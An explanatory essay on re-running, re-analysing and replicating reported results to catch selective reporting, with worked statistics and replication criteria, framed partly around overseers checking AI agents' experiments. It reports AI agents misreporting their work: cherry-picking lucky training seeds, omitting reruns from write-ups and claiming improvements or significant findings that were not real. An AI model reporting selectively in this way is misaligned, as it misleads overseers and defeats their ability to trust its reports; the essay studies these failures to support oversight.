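# Re-running reported results as a check on selective reporting

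## What a re-run adds to a true but selected report

Re-running a reported result means independently repeating the work behind it and comparing the new outcome with the old one. Scientists have long done this with each other's experiments, and people who supervise AI systems now do it with the experiments and analyses those systems report. The sender is the person, team or AI system that obtains results and decides which to report. The receiver acts on the report, for example by adopting a method or funding a project. A receiver who supervises an AI system is its overseer. The receiver usually sees only what the sender chose to report, and that choice causes much of the difficulty.

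### Fabrication, error and selective reporting

A report can mislead through fabrication, error or selective reporting. In fabrication, the sender invents a number. In error, the sender did the work, but a bug or a copying mistake made the reported number wrong. In selective reporting, every number is true, but the sender leaves out the unfavourable results. Selective reporting is the hardest of the three for the receiver to detect.

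In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined papers that AI agents had written about open research problems, in a benchmark where only 21 of 135 submissions passed an integrity audit. They labelled 256 numerical claims by hand. Of the numbers without proper support, about four in five were real values from the agent's own files, attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. An automatic test that searched the files for the number accepted 87–95% of these misattributed values. A better test is to check which run produced the number. A selectively reported number passes both tests, because it exists and the run named in the report did produce it.

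Reading the method closely does little better. For *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers gave AI agents the same data and question but different personas, and told them to be rigorous. The agents reached different conclusions, but AI and human reviewers judged their analyses free of major methodological errors. A user could run many such agents and report only the analysis they preferred, and a referee who saw just that analysis would have nothing to object to.

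A full log of the work would reveal the missing results, and AI agents can leave one. Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, scored 119 agent runs from their execution records and found that only 16–29% of the improvements the agents claimed were real when checked against the logged results. But many people who receive a report never get the log, and human researchers seldom keep one that complete. A re-run doesn't require a full log, only enough detail to repeat the work.

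### Twenty variants that do nothing

Suppose an overseer asks an AI agent to improve a model's training procedure. The agent writes 20 variants of a change to the procedure, trains the model once with each, and compares each test score with the unmodified procedure's average score, which is known precisely from many earlier runs. None of the variants has any real effect, but the measured gains still differ because training involves chance. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, determines things like the model's initial weights and the order in which it sees the data. Suppose the gains follow a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1 point, so that about two thirds of them fall between −1 and +1. The agent reports the best variant and its gain, and leaves out the other 19.

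On average that best gain is +1.87 points. The best of 20 gains is below some value x only if all 20 are, which has probability Φ(x)²⁰, where Φ(x) is the probability that a single gain is below x. The mean of this distribution is 1.87. Biau (2026), in *The Random Analyst*, uses this exact distribution for the largest of many candidate results. The reported gain is also fairly stable, with a standard deviation of about half a point, and the chance that it is negative is less than one in a million.

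Further search adds little, since 100 variants would raise the average only to about +2.51. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) uses a common approximation for the inflation, σ√(2 ln N) for N tries with standard deviation σ, to describe a company that submits identical versions of a model to a public ranking and keeps the best score. For 20 tries the approximation gives 2.45, well above the exact figure. The effect also doesn't depend on the scores being normally distributed. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) restates a classical bound, which implies that 20 independent draws from any one distribution with this standard deviation produce no more than 3.04 points of inflation on average.

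Agents have done much the same thing unprompted. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two frontier models each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better training technique. Lacking real progress, both reran near-identical training runs and used random variation to make their method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up left them out. People may do this too. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) varied only the random seed on three text-classification tasks and found that the scores of transformer models swung dramatically. The researchers thought it likely that some of their colleagues try seeds until the results look good. Picking a lucky seed can make a large difference. In *The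 FID Lottery* (2026), one image generator's luckiest seed reached the same quality after 1 million training steps as its unluckiest did after 2 million, with the same recipe.

### Running the winner again

If the overseer re-runs the winning variant from a report of +1.87 with the agent's own code, data and seed, the computer repeats the same arithmetic and returns +1.87. The match is good evidence against fabrication but no evidence against selection. A fresh seed draws new random noise, so the gain averages 0.

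Real agents show a gap of this kind. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a model that predicts late flights. They scored the model by AUC, the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Retraining from a file that an agent had delivered reproduced the recorded score to within about 0.0002. Repeating the agent's whole run under identical settings gave scores with a standard deviation of 0.0107, about fifty times as large. In these repeats, the agent's own decisions varied as well as the randomness in training.

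The drop from +1.87 to 0 is regression to the mean. An extreme measurement is usually extreme partly because of luck, which a new measurement is unlikely to repeat. If the variants truly differ, the drop is only partial. When true gains vary around 0 with variance τ² and chance adds variance σ², a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of any measured gain is real on average. With both variances at 1, the best of 20 would show about +2.64 and a fresh run would average +1.32. So a disappointing re-run does not prove the variant worthless, and choosing the best of several attempts can be sensible. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that the best of three rule-abiding attempts, chosen on one set of flights, typically beat a single attempt by 0.0081 AUC on flights that no agent had seen. But the winner's original score is misleading if it is read as if it came from a single try.

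Whether a re-run exposes selection depends on what it repeats. If the overseer has a second agent retry all 20 variants with new seeds and report the best, the result will again be about +1.87, usually for a different variant, since the two searches pick the same one only once in 20 times. The two reports will agree, but both will be wrong. Biau gives a starker case with 2,981 candidates, in which the selected results scatter only a third as much as those of an analysis fixed in advance, so selection makes the reported value look more reproducible than honest work. The remedy is to fix the chosen variant before drawing fresh data to test it.

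### Significance, standard error and power

A statistical test would not necessarily have warned the overseer. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect, and researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is 0.05 or less. For one run of one variant, that requires a change of at least 1.96 points in either direction. This threshold limits false positives to 5%, provided that somebody fixed the analysis before seeing the data. With 20 useless variants to choose from, the chance that at least one shows a significant improvement is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%.

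Agents given more freedom do worse. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported significant results between 54% and 98% of the time. This can happen without any intent to deceive. If an agent sees in the data a larger employment effect among teenagers than among adults and then decides to study teenagers, it has already violated a condition the p-value depends on.

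The standard error of an estimate is the standard deviation it would show over many repetitions. If one fresh run has a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of n fresh runs has a standard error of 1/√n points, which is half a point for four runs and a quarter of a point for 16. The standard error measures precision, and a precise estimate can still be far from the truth. Even if the agent reported a correct standard error of 1 beside its +1.87, the reader would not learn that 19 other runs existed.

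The standard error also has to account for the right source of random variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports retraining a model with only the seed changed, to see the spread of results "produced by doing nothing at all". The variance between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that papers normally account for.

Power is the probability that a study finds a significant effect when an effect of a stated size exists. If the variant truly improved scores by 1.87 points, a single new run would have reached significance 46% of the time, and the average of four runs 96% of the time. One non-significant re-run is therefore weak evidence against even a gain of this size. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives figures for comparing two training methods whose scores vary by 5 points from seed to seed: about 16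 seeds per method to support a claimed gain of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2.

### Four kinds of re-run

Running the winner with the old seed and running it with a new one are different checks, and the general vocabulary has four terms:

- Re-execution runs the original code on the original data.
- Re-analysis takes the original data and analyses them in another defensible way.
- Replication tests the same claim on data that the original work did not use. A training run with a fresh seed belongs here, since it yields a new measurement.
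- Replay resets an AI agent and has it choose and carry out the analysis again, on the same or altered data.

Other authors use these words differently, sometimes in opposite senses. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) reserves "reproducibility" for getting consistent results from the original data and code and "replicability" for getting consistent results from new data, whereas the Association for Computing Machinery had used "replicability" for work that reuses the original authors' materials. The confusion affects the people whose work is checked. *The Meaning of Failed Replications* (Clemens, 2015) notes that when the same method gives a different answer on the same population, the cause must be chance, error or fraud, while a re-analysis with altered methods may differ without anyone having made a mistake. Selective reporting doesn't fit neatly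 into that list, because the agent's +1.87 arose by chance but the agent chose which chance result to report.

### Correcting a result, estimating reliability, deterring selection

People re-run results for different reasons, and a design that serves one of them can be nearly useless for another.

If the receiver wants to correct a single result before acting on it, it makes sense to pick a report that matters and looks doubtful, and to re-run it enough times to settle the question. *How Much Should We Spend on Scientific Replication?* (2025), from the think tank Institute for Progress, attributes most of a replication's value to the chance of overturning a finding, since most researchers build on a study without waiting for anyone to confirm it.

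To estimate how reliable a sender or a whole field is, we need a random sample of reports, including dull ones. A sample of suspicious reports would make the sender look less reliable than it is, and a sample of volunteers would probably make it look more reliable. Hamermesh (2007), in *Replication in Economics*, raises this concern about volunteers in a project at the *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking*, whose editor asked authors for their data and received them from about a third. Few of the mistakes found were severe, but the authors who responded may have been the more careful ones.

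Each re-run can be small for this purpose. One fresh seed is weak evidence about any single report from the agent, but across 50 reports, each the best of 20 useless variants, one fresh seed per report would estimate the average inflation at 1.87 points with a standard error of 0.16. The direction of the misses is also evidence of selection. If an honest sender reports one run of a useless variant, the re-run comes out lower half the time. After a best-of-20 search, it comes out lower 20 times in 21, because the fresh run would have to beat all 20 originals to come out higher.

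Deterrence works earlier, by influencing what the sender decides to report. Before choosing, the sender has to expect that a re-run may follow and that a contradiction will hurt them, so the receiver needs to announce the policy in advance and keep to it. How often the receiver must check depends on how much the sender gains from selective reporting. Hamermesh judged that replication in economics was mostly "a threat that might keep potential cheaters honest", and his own survey shows how weak the threat was. Authors in two labour economics journals had received one request for their data on average, and more than half had received none. A deterrent that works also leaves few selected reports to find, so it will look like a waste of money if judged by the number of results overturned.

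## Choosing between re-execution, re-analysis and replication

A receiver who wants to check a report can run the sender's code again, analyse the sender's data differently, or gather new data. Each option usually takes more resources than the one before. Each also detects different faults, so the earlier checks are not just weaker versions of the later ones.

| Fault | Re-execution | Re-analysis | Replication |
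|---|---|---|---|
| Invented or miscopied number | Yes | Usually | Only if the number is far off |
| Bug in the code | Only if someone also reads the code | Yes, if the checker writes new code | Yes, if the checker writes new code |
| Choice among analyses | No | Often | Yes |
| Choice among noisy runs or experiments | No | Weakly | Yes |
| Invented data | No | Rarely | Yes, if the claimed effect is not real |
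| Flawed design that the checker copies | No | Sometimes | No |

### Re-execution

A checker re-executing an analysis needs the code, the exact data file, the software versions and, if the analysis used randomness, the random seeds. The checker runs the code and compares each reported number with the matching output. A regression on survey data runs in minutes, so most of the checker's time goes to fixing missing packages and broken file paths. Retraining a model takes as much computing as the original run.

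This check detects invented numbers, copying mistakes and results from another version of the data. It cannot detect selection, as we saw with the agent's +1.87. A result is a function f(D, c, s) of the data, the code and the seed, so rerunning a cherry-picked result with the same inputs returns exactly the same number, whether the sender tried one combination or 20,000. An honest report is equally certain to pass, so a pass doesn't change the odds that the result was selected.

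Re-execution also misses bugs, because the code repeats them. The Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who re-check published social science, examined 110 recent articles from leading economics and political science journals. Brodeur, Mikola and Cook (2024), in *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, reported that over 85% of the results re-executed, yet about a quarter of the studies contained coding errors more serious than a missing package. Some of the faulty code must therefore have run without trouble. In the worst cases, authors had duplicated observations on a large scale, mislabelled who received the treatment, or used a different estimator from the one in the article. Finding such errors requires reading the code alongside the article, since running it would not reveal them.

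Often the checker cannot get that far because the materials are missing. The *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking*, whose editor had once asked authors for their data with little success, began requiring authors to deposit both data and code in 1996. McCullough, McGeary and Harrison (2006) tested the archive in *Lessons from the JMCB Archive* and found that fewer than 15 of more than 150 empirical articles could be replicated, by which they meant re-executed. According to a summary of the study in Angry Bear's *Economics and Replicability*, 69 of 193 empirical papers had something in the archive, and 58 had both data and code. After writing to authors, the three economists had enough material to attempt 62 papers, and they succeeded with 14. The editors then adopted a few of their recommendations, but McCullough checked again in *Got Replicability?* and found that the new procedures were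 not working either.

The largest recent test comes from SCORE, a programme in which 865 researchers assessed social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives the final figures. Data were available for only 24% of a sample of 600 papers. Checkers tested 143 papers, rebuilding the dataset from public sources for some of them, and got at least approximately the reported result for 74% and precisely the reported result for 54%. Those rates were 91% and 77% when the checkers had the original data and code, and 38% and 11% when they had to rebuild the dataset.

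Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, defined these outcomes before testing. "Precise" meant that every statistic matched, while "approximate" allowed deviations of up to 15%, or up to 0.05 for a p-value. The p-value tolerance is generous, since 0.04 could become 0.08 and still count as approximate. The test was also broader than strict re-execution, because checkers without the code wrote their own from the article's description. For roughly six in ten of the papers with both code and data, checkers had to do little more than run the code.

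A mismatch can also be the checker's fault. *The reliability of replications* describes an experiment that randomly assigned teams to receive either the original code or only a description of the methods and results. Teams with the code matched the original sign and side of the significance threshold for 95.7% of results, and teams without it for 89.3%. Agreement to two decimal places was lower, at 76.9% with the code and 48.1% without it. The teams' workflows contained both mistakes and small differences in procedure. A receiver who treats every second-decimal mismatch as a sign of trouble will therefore accuse many honest senders, especially when the code is missing.

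Better sharing of data and code has made re-execution much more practical. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for the Institute's 110 articles. The 12 journals it covers provided data and code for 59% of papers in 2014 and close to 90% in 2021–2023. Journals that hired a data editor to enforce their sharing policy often made much of their progress within a year. The 85% success rate is probably close to the best that social science currently achieves, because it comes from journals with unusually strict policies and from articles that were not a random sample.

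### Re-analysis

Re-analysis requires the data and someone who knows the subject well enough to judge which alternative analyses are reasonable. Raw data are more useful than cleaned data, because researchers make many choices during cleaning, such as whom to exclude. Only about 30% of the Institute's articles came with the raw data and the cleaning code.

The checker writes down the claim and lists the choices behind it, such as how to code the outcome, whom to include, which control variables to add and how to compute the standard errors. The checker then picks defensible alternatives before seeing their results, runs them all and reports them all. The Institute's teams spent an average of 13 working days per article on re-execution and re-analysis together, and some spent far longer.

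Re-analysis can expose selection because a sender who picks the most favourable of many analyses reports a result at the edge of what reasonable analysts would find. Suppose the true effect is zero and estimates of it have a variance of 1. Three quarters of that variance comes from luck in the data, which every analysis of the same dataset shares, and one quarter comes from the choice of analysis. If the sender tries 20 independent analyses on one dataset and reports the best, the reported estimate averages +0.93. Another defensible analysis of the same dataset, chosen without regard to its result, averages 0.

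Suppose instead that the sender runs 20 experiments, analyses each in the same way and reports the best one. The estimate averages +1.87, as with the 20 useless training variants. Re-analysis of the winning dataset still gives +1.40 on average, because the data were favourable by chance and this affects every analysis of them. Only new data would bring the average back to 0. If a result survives many re-analyses, the receiver learns something about the choice of analysis but little about how many experiments the sender left out.

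*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), by Aczel and colleagues, reports SCORE's robustness study. For one claim from each of 100 studies, at least five analysts independently re-analysed the original data, and other researchers reviewed whether the analysts' methods were statistically appropriate. The Center for Open Science gives the results in Cohen's d, which expresses an effect in standard deviations of the outcome. Only 34% of the re-analyses came within 0.05 of the original effect, and 57% came within 0.2. Even so, analysts reached the original conclusion 74% of the time. They found no effect or an inconclusive one 24% of the time, and the opposite effect 2% of the time.

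The Institute's figures are similar, although its teams chose their own robustness checks and often changed one thing at a time. In the 2026 paper, 72% of the re-analyses of statistically significant estimates were still significant in the same direction. The type of change made a large difference:

- 78% survived when the team changed the control variables or recoded the main explanatory variable.
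- 64% survived when the team changed the sample, for example by excluding outliers.
- 45% survived when the team recoded the outcome, though this figure rests on only 96 re-analyses, all in economics.

A checker with little time should probably begin with the outcome and the sample, because different choices there most often change the result. Only three studies with significant results lost significance on every result that was re-analysed. IFP used the Institute's reports to assess each paper as a whole, and judged that the checks had overturned the conclusions in about 3.5% of cases and substantially weakened them in another 16.5%.

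### What disagreement between analyses can prove

The Institute's results contain some evidence of selection. The published test statistics cluster just above the threshold for significance, as they would if authors or journals favoured significant results. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* found no such cluster in the re-analyses, and the share of significant results fell from 53% to 43%. This is good evidence about the literature as a whole, but it does not identify which articles benefited from selection or distinguish authors who searched for a significant result from journals that rejected the others.

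The sizes of the effects suggest that the selection was milder than in the example of 20 analyses. If each published estimate had been the largest of 20 independent analyses, a further analysis would come out smaller about 95% of the time. In the 2024 report, Brodeur and colleagues found that 52% of re-analysis estimates were smaller than the original, hardly more than the 50% expected from honest reporting. In the final results, the median effect was 99% of the published one. Authors may have searched for significance rather than size, which they can do by changing the standard errors or by stopping as soon as a result crosses the threshold. This is consistent with the 2024 report, in which the average statistical significance of a re-analysis was 77% of the original.

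For a single report, disagreement between two defensible analyses proves very little. They may estimate different quantities, since adding a control variable or dropping outliers can change what is being estimated. Every result would also fail if losing significance in one specification counted as failure, because, as Clemens points out, such a specification is trivial to find.

Results near the significance threshold are especially fragile. In the 2024 report, half of the estimates that were significant at the 10% level but not at the 5% level were no longer significant at the 10% level after re-analysis. A small change to the sample can make an estimate in that range lose significance even if it was not selectively reported.

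SCORE's analysts reached a different conclusion from the original about a quarter of the time, and some of those originals were presumably honest, so one dissenting analysis is weak evidence of selective reporting. Several that all differ from the original in the same direction are more informative. Suppose five checkers each run an independent analysis from the same pool of defensible ones that the sender drew on. The sender's result will beat all five with probability 1/6, or about 17%, if the sender ran only one analysis, and with probability 20/25, or 80%, if the sender reported the best of 20. If all five do fall below the reported result, the odds of selection rise by a factor of 4.8. A receiver who initially thought selection 20% likely should now think it about 55% likely, which justifies a further check but not an accusation.

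Teams that check a result may also report selectively. A team that hopes to overturn a famous result can try many specifications and report only those that fail, which the Institute calls reverse specification searching. It tells its teams that the goal is to test the results, not to break them, and only 3.6% of teams said they picked an article because they doubted it. More experienced teams found less robustness. The 2026 paper interprets this as skill at finding real weaknesses, although experienced researchers would also be better at finding a specification that fails. Fixing the list of alternative specifications in advance prevents such selective reporting, as does having a reviewer judge the methods without seeing the results.

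### Replication

Replication requires a precise description of the method and a budget for new data, but not the sender's data or code, so it is still possible for many of the papers whose data SCORE could not obtain. Before collecting data, the checker commits to the claim and the analysis exactly as the report gives them and decides how much to collect. The checker then collects the data, runs that analysis once and compares the result with the reported one.

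The resources needed to repeat a result vary widely. IFP cites a project that repeated preclinical cancer experiments at an average of $52,574 per paper, and puts the full cost at about $75,000 including administration and donated supplies, a quarter of its estimate for an original biomedical paper. For the AI agent that tried 20 variants of a training procedure, one fresh run of the winning variant takes only a twentieth of the compute used in the agent's search.

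Replication is the only one of the three checks that deals fully with a choice among noisy runs, because new data remove both the luck of the original sample and the advantage of a hand-picked analysis. About half of SCORE's new-data replications succeeded, compared with the 74% of re-analyses that reached the original conclusion. When the Institute's teams added new data, 87% of those re-analyses stayed significant. But they could do this only where comparable data existed, such as a later wave of the same survey, so the 87% is not an estimate for the field.

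A failed replication does not show which fault caused the failure, and a successful one can repeat the original mistake. If test questions leaked into a model's training data, retraining on the same data with a new seed will confirm the inflated score. New data may also come from a different population. Clemens contrasts two experiments in an African district, each repeated 15 years later. Giving people the same vitamin supplement might still test the original claim if whatever affects its benefits has barely changed. Giving them free mobile phones would test a new claim, because the role of phones there has changed so much.

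### Which check to use

If the worry is error or fabrication, the receiver should re-execute the work and have someone compare the code with the report. If the code is missing, the next best option is to rewrite it from the description. This will probably cause more false alarms, so the receiver should ask the sender about a mismatch before drawing conclusions.

If the sender may have chosen among analyses, the receiver should commission several re-analyses, not just one, from a list fixed in advance and see where the reported result falls among them. If the sender is an AI agent, the receiver can also replay it to sample the analyses it might have chosen. Where new data are easy to get, applying the reported analysis to them is simpler and also tests for luck in the original sample.

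A receiver who worries that the sender chose among noisy runs or experiments should go straight to replication, because even re-analysis removes only part of the resulting inflation.

A receiver with no particular suspicion can begin with re-execution when it takes only an hour, since it may catch a typing error before anyone spends $75,000 on a replication. But a pass should not count as a reason to skip the other checks. SCORE found that its measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another, so a paper's success on one is a poor guide to the rest. The argument for starting with re-execution mostly doesn't apply to trained models, because a run with the old seed uses as much computing as a run with a new one. The new seed is the better choice unless the overseer suspects that the agent invented or miscopied the number.

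## Sizing a replication and judging whether it agrees

A checker replicating a result has to choose how much new data to collect and which outcomes would count against the report. For the agent that reported the best of 20 useless variants, the average gain over m fresh seeds has a standard error of 1/√m points.

### How many fresh seeds

A replication has 90% power when the true gain δ is 1.28 standard errors above the significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors, because a normally distributed average falls more than 1.28 standard errors below its true value only 10% of the time. δ must therefore equal 3.24 standard errors, which requires m = (3.24/δ)² seeds.

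If the true gain is the reported +1.87, 3 seeds are enough. If the true gain is half that, the overseer needs 12 seeds, and 3 would detect the gain only 37% of the time.

Replicators usually put the reported effect into a formula like this one and aim for 80% or 90% power, as *The assessment of replicability using the sum of p-values* (2024) describes. This approach goes wrong even when all the original researchers were honest.

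### Why sizing to the reported effect fails

*Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Selective Publication?* (Vu, 2022) gives an example in which a drug has a true effect of 2.5 and many independent teams each estimate it with a standard error of 1. About 71% of the teams get a significant positive result. Replicators then take each significant estimate X and collect enough data to detect an effect of size X with 90% power, which means a standard error of X/3.24. Only 77% of the replications are significant with the same sign, even though nobody manipulates anything and the drug works equally well in every study.

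One reason is that the significant original estimates are inflated. They average 2.99 because estimates below 1.96 are excluded. A replication designed to detect an effect of 2.99 has only 77% power to detect the true effect of 2.5.

The power function is also curved, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. If an original comes out 1 too high, at 3.5, the replication will be too small and will succeed 64% of the time, 26 percentage points below the 90% target. If it comes out 1 too low, at 1.5, the replication will be larger than necessary, but its success rate will rise by less than 10 points, to almost 100%. Even if the replicators repeated every study, significant or not, so that the originals were right on average, only about 83% of the replications would succeed.

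Finally, some original estimates have the wrong sign. A replication of one of these counts as a success only if it is also statistically significant with the wrong sign, which happens less than 2.5% of the time. This hardly matters in Vu's example, but if the true effect were only half a standard error, about 9% of the significant original estimates would have the wrong sign.

Vu found in *Why Are Replication Rates So Low?* (2023) that the curvature explains almost the whole gap in real data from economics and psychology. The inflation matters less there because significant results also tend to come from larger true effects, which are easier to replicate. The gap is widest for low-powered originals. If the original had 33% power, a replication planned for 90% power succeeds only about half the time. Simonsohn (2013) similarly calculated in *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed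 Effect Size* that if the originals had 50% power, replications planned for 80% power have only 51%.

A replicator can account for the noise in the original estimate. *Power Calculations for Replication Studies* (2020) treats the true effect as uncertain, with a distribution centred on the original estimate and a spread equal to its standard error. On that assumption, 3 fresh seeds have about a 74% chance of confirming a report of +1.87, rather than 90%. This still assumes that the report is unbiased. If the variant has no effect, the chance is 2.5% however many seeds the overseer uses.

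### Choosing a smaller target

The simplest correction is to size the replication to detect a fraction of the reported effect. Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues (2026), in *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence*, recommend 90% power to detect half to two-thirds of it. This requires roughly six to ten times the original sample if the original p-value was close to 0.05. For the agent's +1.87, it requires 7 to 12 seeds.

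The discount can also be larger when the original estimate is small relative to its standard error, as in the shrinkage towards zero used by *Bayesian Approaches to Designing Replication Studies* (2022). A standard version multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/z², where z is the estimate divided by its standard error. This reduces +1.87 to about +1.33, so the replication needs 6 seeds.

Simonsohn prefers to ignore the reported effect size and collect 2.5 times the original sample. If the true effect is zero, a replication of that size has an 80% chance of showing that the effect is too small for the original study to have reliably detected. In *The 90x75x50 heuristic* (Simonsohn, 2016), he criticised a plan to seek 90% power for 75% of the original effect and, if that failed, to try again for 50%. Under that plan, the replication's sample size varies with the noise in the original estimate. For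 one hypothetical study with 50 people per group, the recommended first replication averaged 133 per group, with a standard deviation of 50. The plan was most wasteful when the effect did not exist, because the replications then used about 12 times the original sample.

That is a good argument against using a lot of compute on false results, but the 2.5 rule depends on the original having had reasonable power. Simonsohn found little to gain from a larger replication if the original had even 40% power. The agent's single run had only 15% power to detect a true gain half the reported size. Applying the rule to one run gives about 3 seeds, which would usually miss such a gain.

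An overseer can often do better by sizing the replication to detect the smallest gain that would change the decision, because selective reporting cannot distort that threshold. If a variant is worth adopting only when it adds at least 1 point, the formula gives 11 seeds, whatever the agent reported.

### Eight criteria, one pair of results

Suppose the agent reports a gain of +2.5 from one run, with a standard error of 1, and a re-run with four new seeds averages +0.9, with a standard error of 0.5. Whether the re-run agrees with the report depends on the criterion.

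| Criterion | Agreement means that | Result | Agrees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significance, same direction | The re-run is significant with the original's sign | 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, below 1.96 | No |
| Re-run's confidence interval | It contains the original estimate | −0.08 to 1.88 | No |
| Original's confidence interval | It contains the re-run estimate | 0.54 to 4.46 | Yes |
| Prediction interval | The two differ by no more than the noise in both would explain | 0.31 to 4.69 | Yes |
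| Small telescopes | The re-run is not significantly below an effect the original had a 33% chance of detecting | 0.9 is 1.24 standard errors below 1.52; rejection needs 1.645 | Yes |
| Sceptical p-value | The re-run would surprise someone who doubted the original | 0.062, above 0.025 | No |
| Meta-analysis | The two results combined are significant | 1.22, p = 0.006 | Yes |
| Replication Bayes factor | The re-run fits the original estimate better than it fits zero | 0.81, below 1 | No |

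A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of an estimate. The prediction interval is wider because it combines the standard errors of the original and the replication, √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.12. The meta-analysis weights each result by its precision, so the four new seeds together count four times as much as the original run. The replication Bayes factor is the probability of the new result if the original estimate is right, allowing for that estimate's uncertainty, divided by the probability of the new result if the true gain is zero.

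The sceptical p-value comes from *A New Standard for the Analysis and Design of Replication Studies* (2018). It is based on a hypothetical sceptic who expects gains near zero, just firmly enough that the report of +2.5 fails to convince them. Here the sceptic's expectation is a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1.26. A re-run result of +0.9 is quite ordinary on that view, so it doesn't refute the sceptic. The sceptical p-value is the strictest level at which the re-run would refute a sceptic constructed in this way, and its raw value here is 0.11. Comparing the raw value with ordinary thresholds is very stringent, so *The sceptical Bayes factor for the assessment of replication success* (2020) describes a recalibration, which gives the 0.062 in the table.

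This disagreement also occurs elsewhere. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, applied 13 criteria to SCORE's replications and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on the criterion.

### Matching the criterion to the purpose

If the receiver wants to know whether there is any real effect, significance in the same direction is a sensible criterion, provided the re-run has enough power. But it doesn't account for the size of the effect, so a very precise re-run at +0.3 would count as confirming a report of +2.5. Holzmeister and colleagues therefore pair it with the relative effect size, which is 0.9/2.5, or 36%, in the example.

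To test whether the report was exaggerated, the receiver should use the prediction interval rather than the re-run's own confidence interval, which ignores the noise in the original. With four fresh seeds, the confidence interval would exclude 38% of honest single-run reports, and more seeds would make this worse. The prediction interval, however, may miss exaggeration when the original was noisy. Around a single-run report of +1.87, it extends at least 1.96 points each way no matter how many seeds the re-run uses. It therefore always contains zero, and this test could never show that the useless variant's report was exaggerated. To make that possible, the overseer would have to require several runs in the original report.

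The small telescopes method, from Simonsohn's *Small telescopes* (2015), is for interpreting failed replications. A non-significant re-run may show that the effect is negligible, or it may be too noisy to show anything. The +0.9 result is too noisy, because it is compatible with both zero and a useful gain. A post on Data Colada, Simonsohn's blog with two colleagues, reports that about 30% of the replications in a large psychology project were inconclusive in this sense. A Bayesian method gave a similar figure.

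The sceptical p-value suits a receiver who wants strong evidence and distrusts effects that shrink on replication. *Assessing replicability with the sceptical p-value* (2022) describes a version in which an original result that just misses significance, like the agent's +1.87, can count as replicated only if the replication finds a larger effect.

Pooling the original result with the replication in a meta-analysis gives the most precise estimate if the original wasn't selected, but if it was, the pooled estimate is still biased. Combining the best-of-20 report with four fresh seeds would overstate the gain by an average of 1.87/5, or 0.37 points. An overseer who suspects selection should estimate the gain from the fresh seeds alone.

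Two studies that agree can also provide no more evidence for an effect than two that seem to conflict. Alongi, Altoè and Parmigiani (2026), in *The Quantification of Replicability*, compare two pairs of studies and calculate the probability that each effect exceeds a threshold of 0.1. The probabilities are nearly 100% and 50% in one pair, which seems to show a conflict, and 88% and 83% in the other. Yet the probability that the shared underlying effect exceeds the threshold is about 80% for both pairs. Alongi and colleagues recommend reporting such probabilities instead of a verdict of success or failure. For the overseer's decision about the variant, such a probability is more useful than any "yes" or "no" in the table. If the threshold for adopting the variant were half a point, and the overseer had no prior view of the gain, the four fresh seeds averaging +0.9 would put the probability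 of exceeding it at 79%.

### Detection and false alarm probabilities

A policy of checks still needs a rule for deciding when a re-run contradicts a report. Suppose the overseer runs four fresh seeds and applies a one-sided test at the 2.5% level. The re-run then contradicts the report if the average gain is below 1.96 × 0.5 = 0.98.

The detection probability d is the chance that the fresh average falls below 0.98 when the original report was produced by selection. The best of 20 useless variants has a true gain of 0, so d = Φ(0.98/0.5) = Φ(1.96) ≈ 0.975.

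The false alarm probability a is the same chance calculated for an honest report, and it depends strongly on the true gain of the sender's variant. If the true gain is 1.87, a = Φ((0.98 − 1.87)/0.5) = Φ(−1.78), or about 0.04. If the true gain is 1, a = Φ(−0.04), or about 0.48.

| Fresh seeds | d, useless variant | a, true gain 1.87 | a, true gain 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.975 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.975 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
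| 12 | 0.975 | under 0.001 | 0.07 |

Running more seeds leaves d unchanged and reduces a, so the extra computing protects honest senders. A replication with a single seed seems to detect selective reporting well only because it contradicts almost every result.

These values of d assume that the variants do nothing. If true gains vary with a variance of 1, as in the earlier example of partial regression to the mean, the best of 20 variants has an average reported gain of +2.64 and an average true gain of +1.32. A replication with four fresh seeds then contradicts the report only about 36% of the time, even though the reported gain is double the true one. The test is therefore better at detecting results with no real gain than results that exaggerate a real one.

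### What one failure shows, and what a run of failures adds

A single contradiction can come from selection, bad luck or changed conditions. Suppose the overseer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a report shows the best of 20 useless variants and an 80% chance that it is honest. If an honestly reported variant would have a true gain of 1.87, a contradiction is 26 times as likely under selection as under honest reporting, and seeing one raises the probability of selection to 87%. If the true gain would be 1, a contradiction is only twice as likely under selection, and the probability rises to about 33%. The overseer cannot choose between these conclusions from the re-run result alone, because it is the same in both cases.

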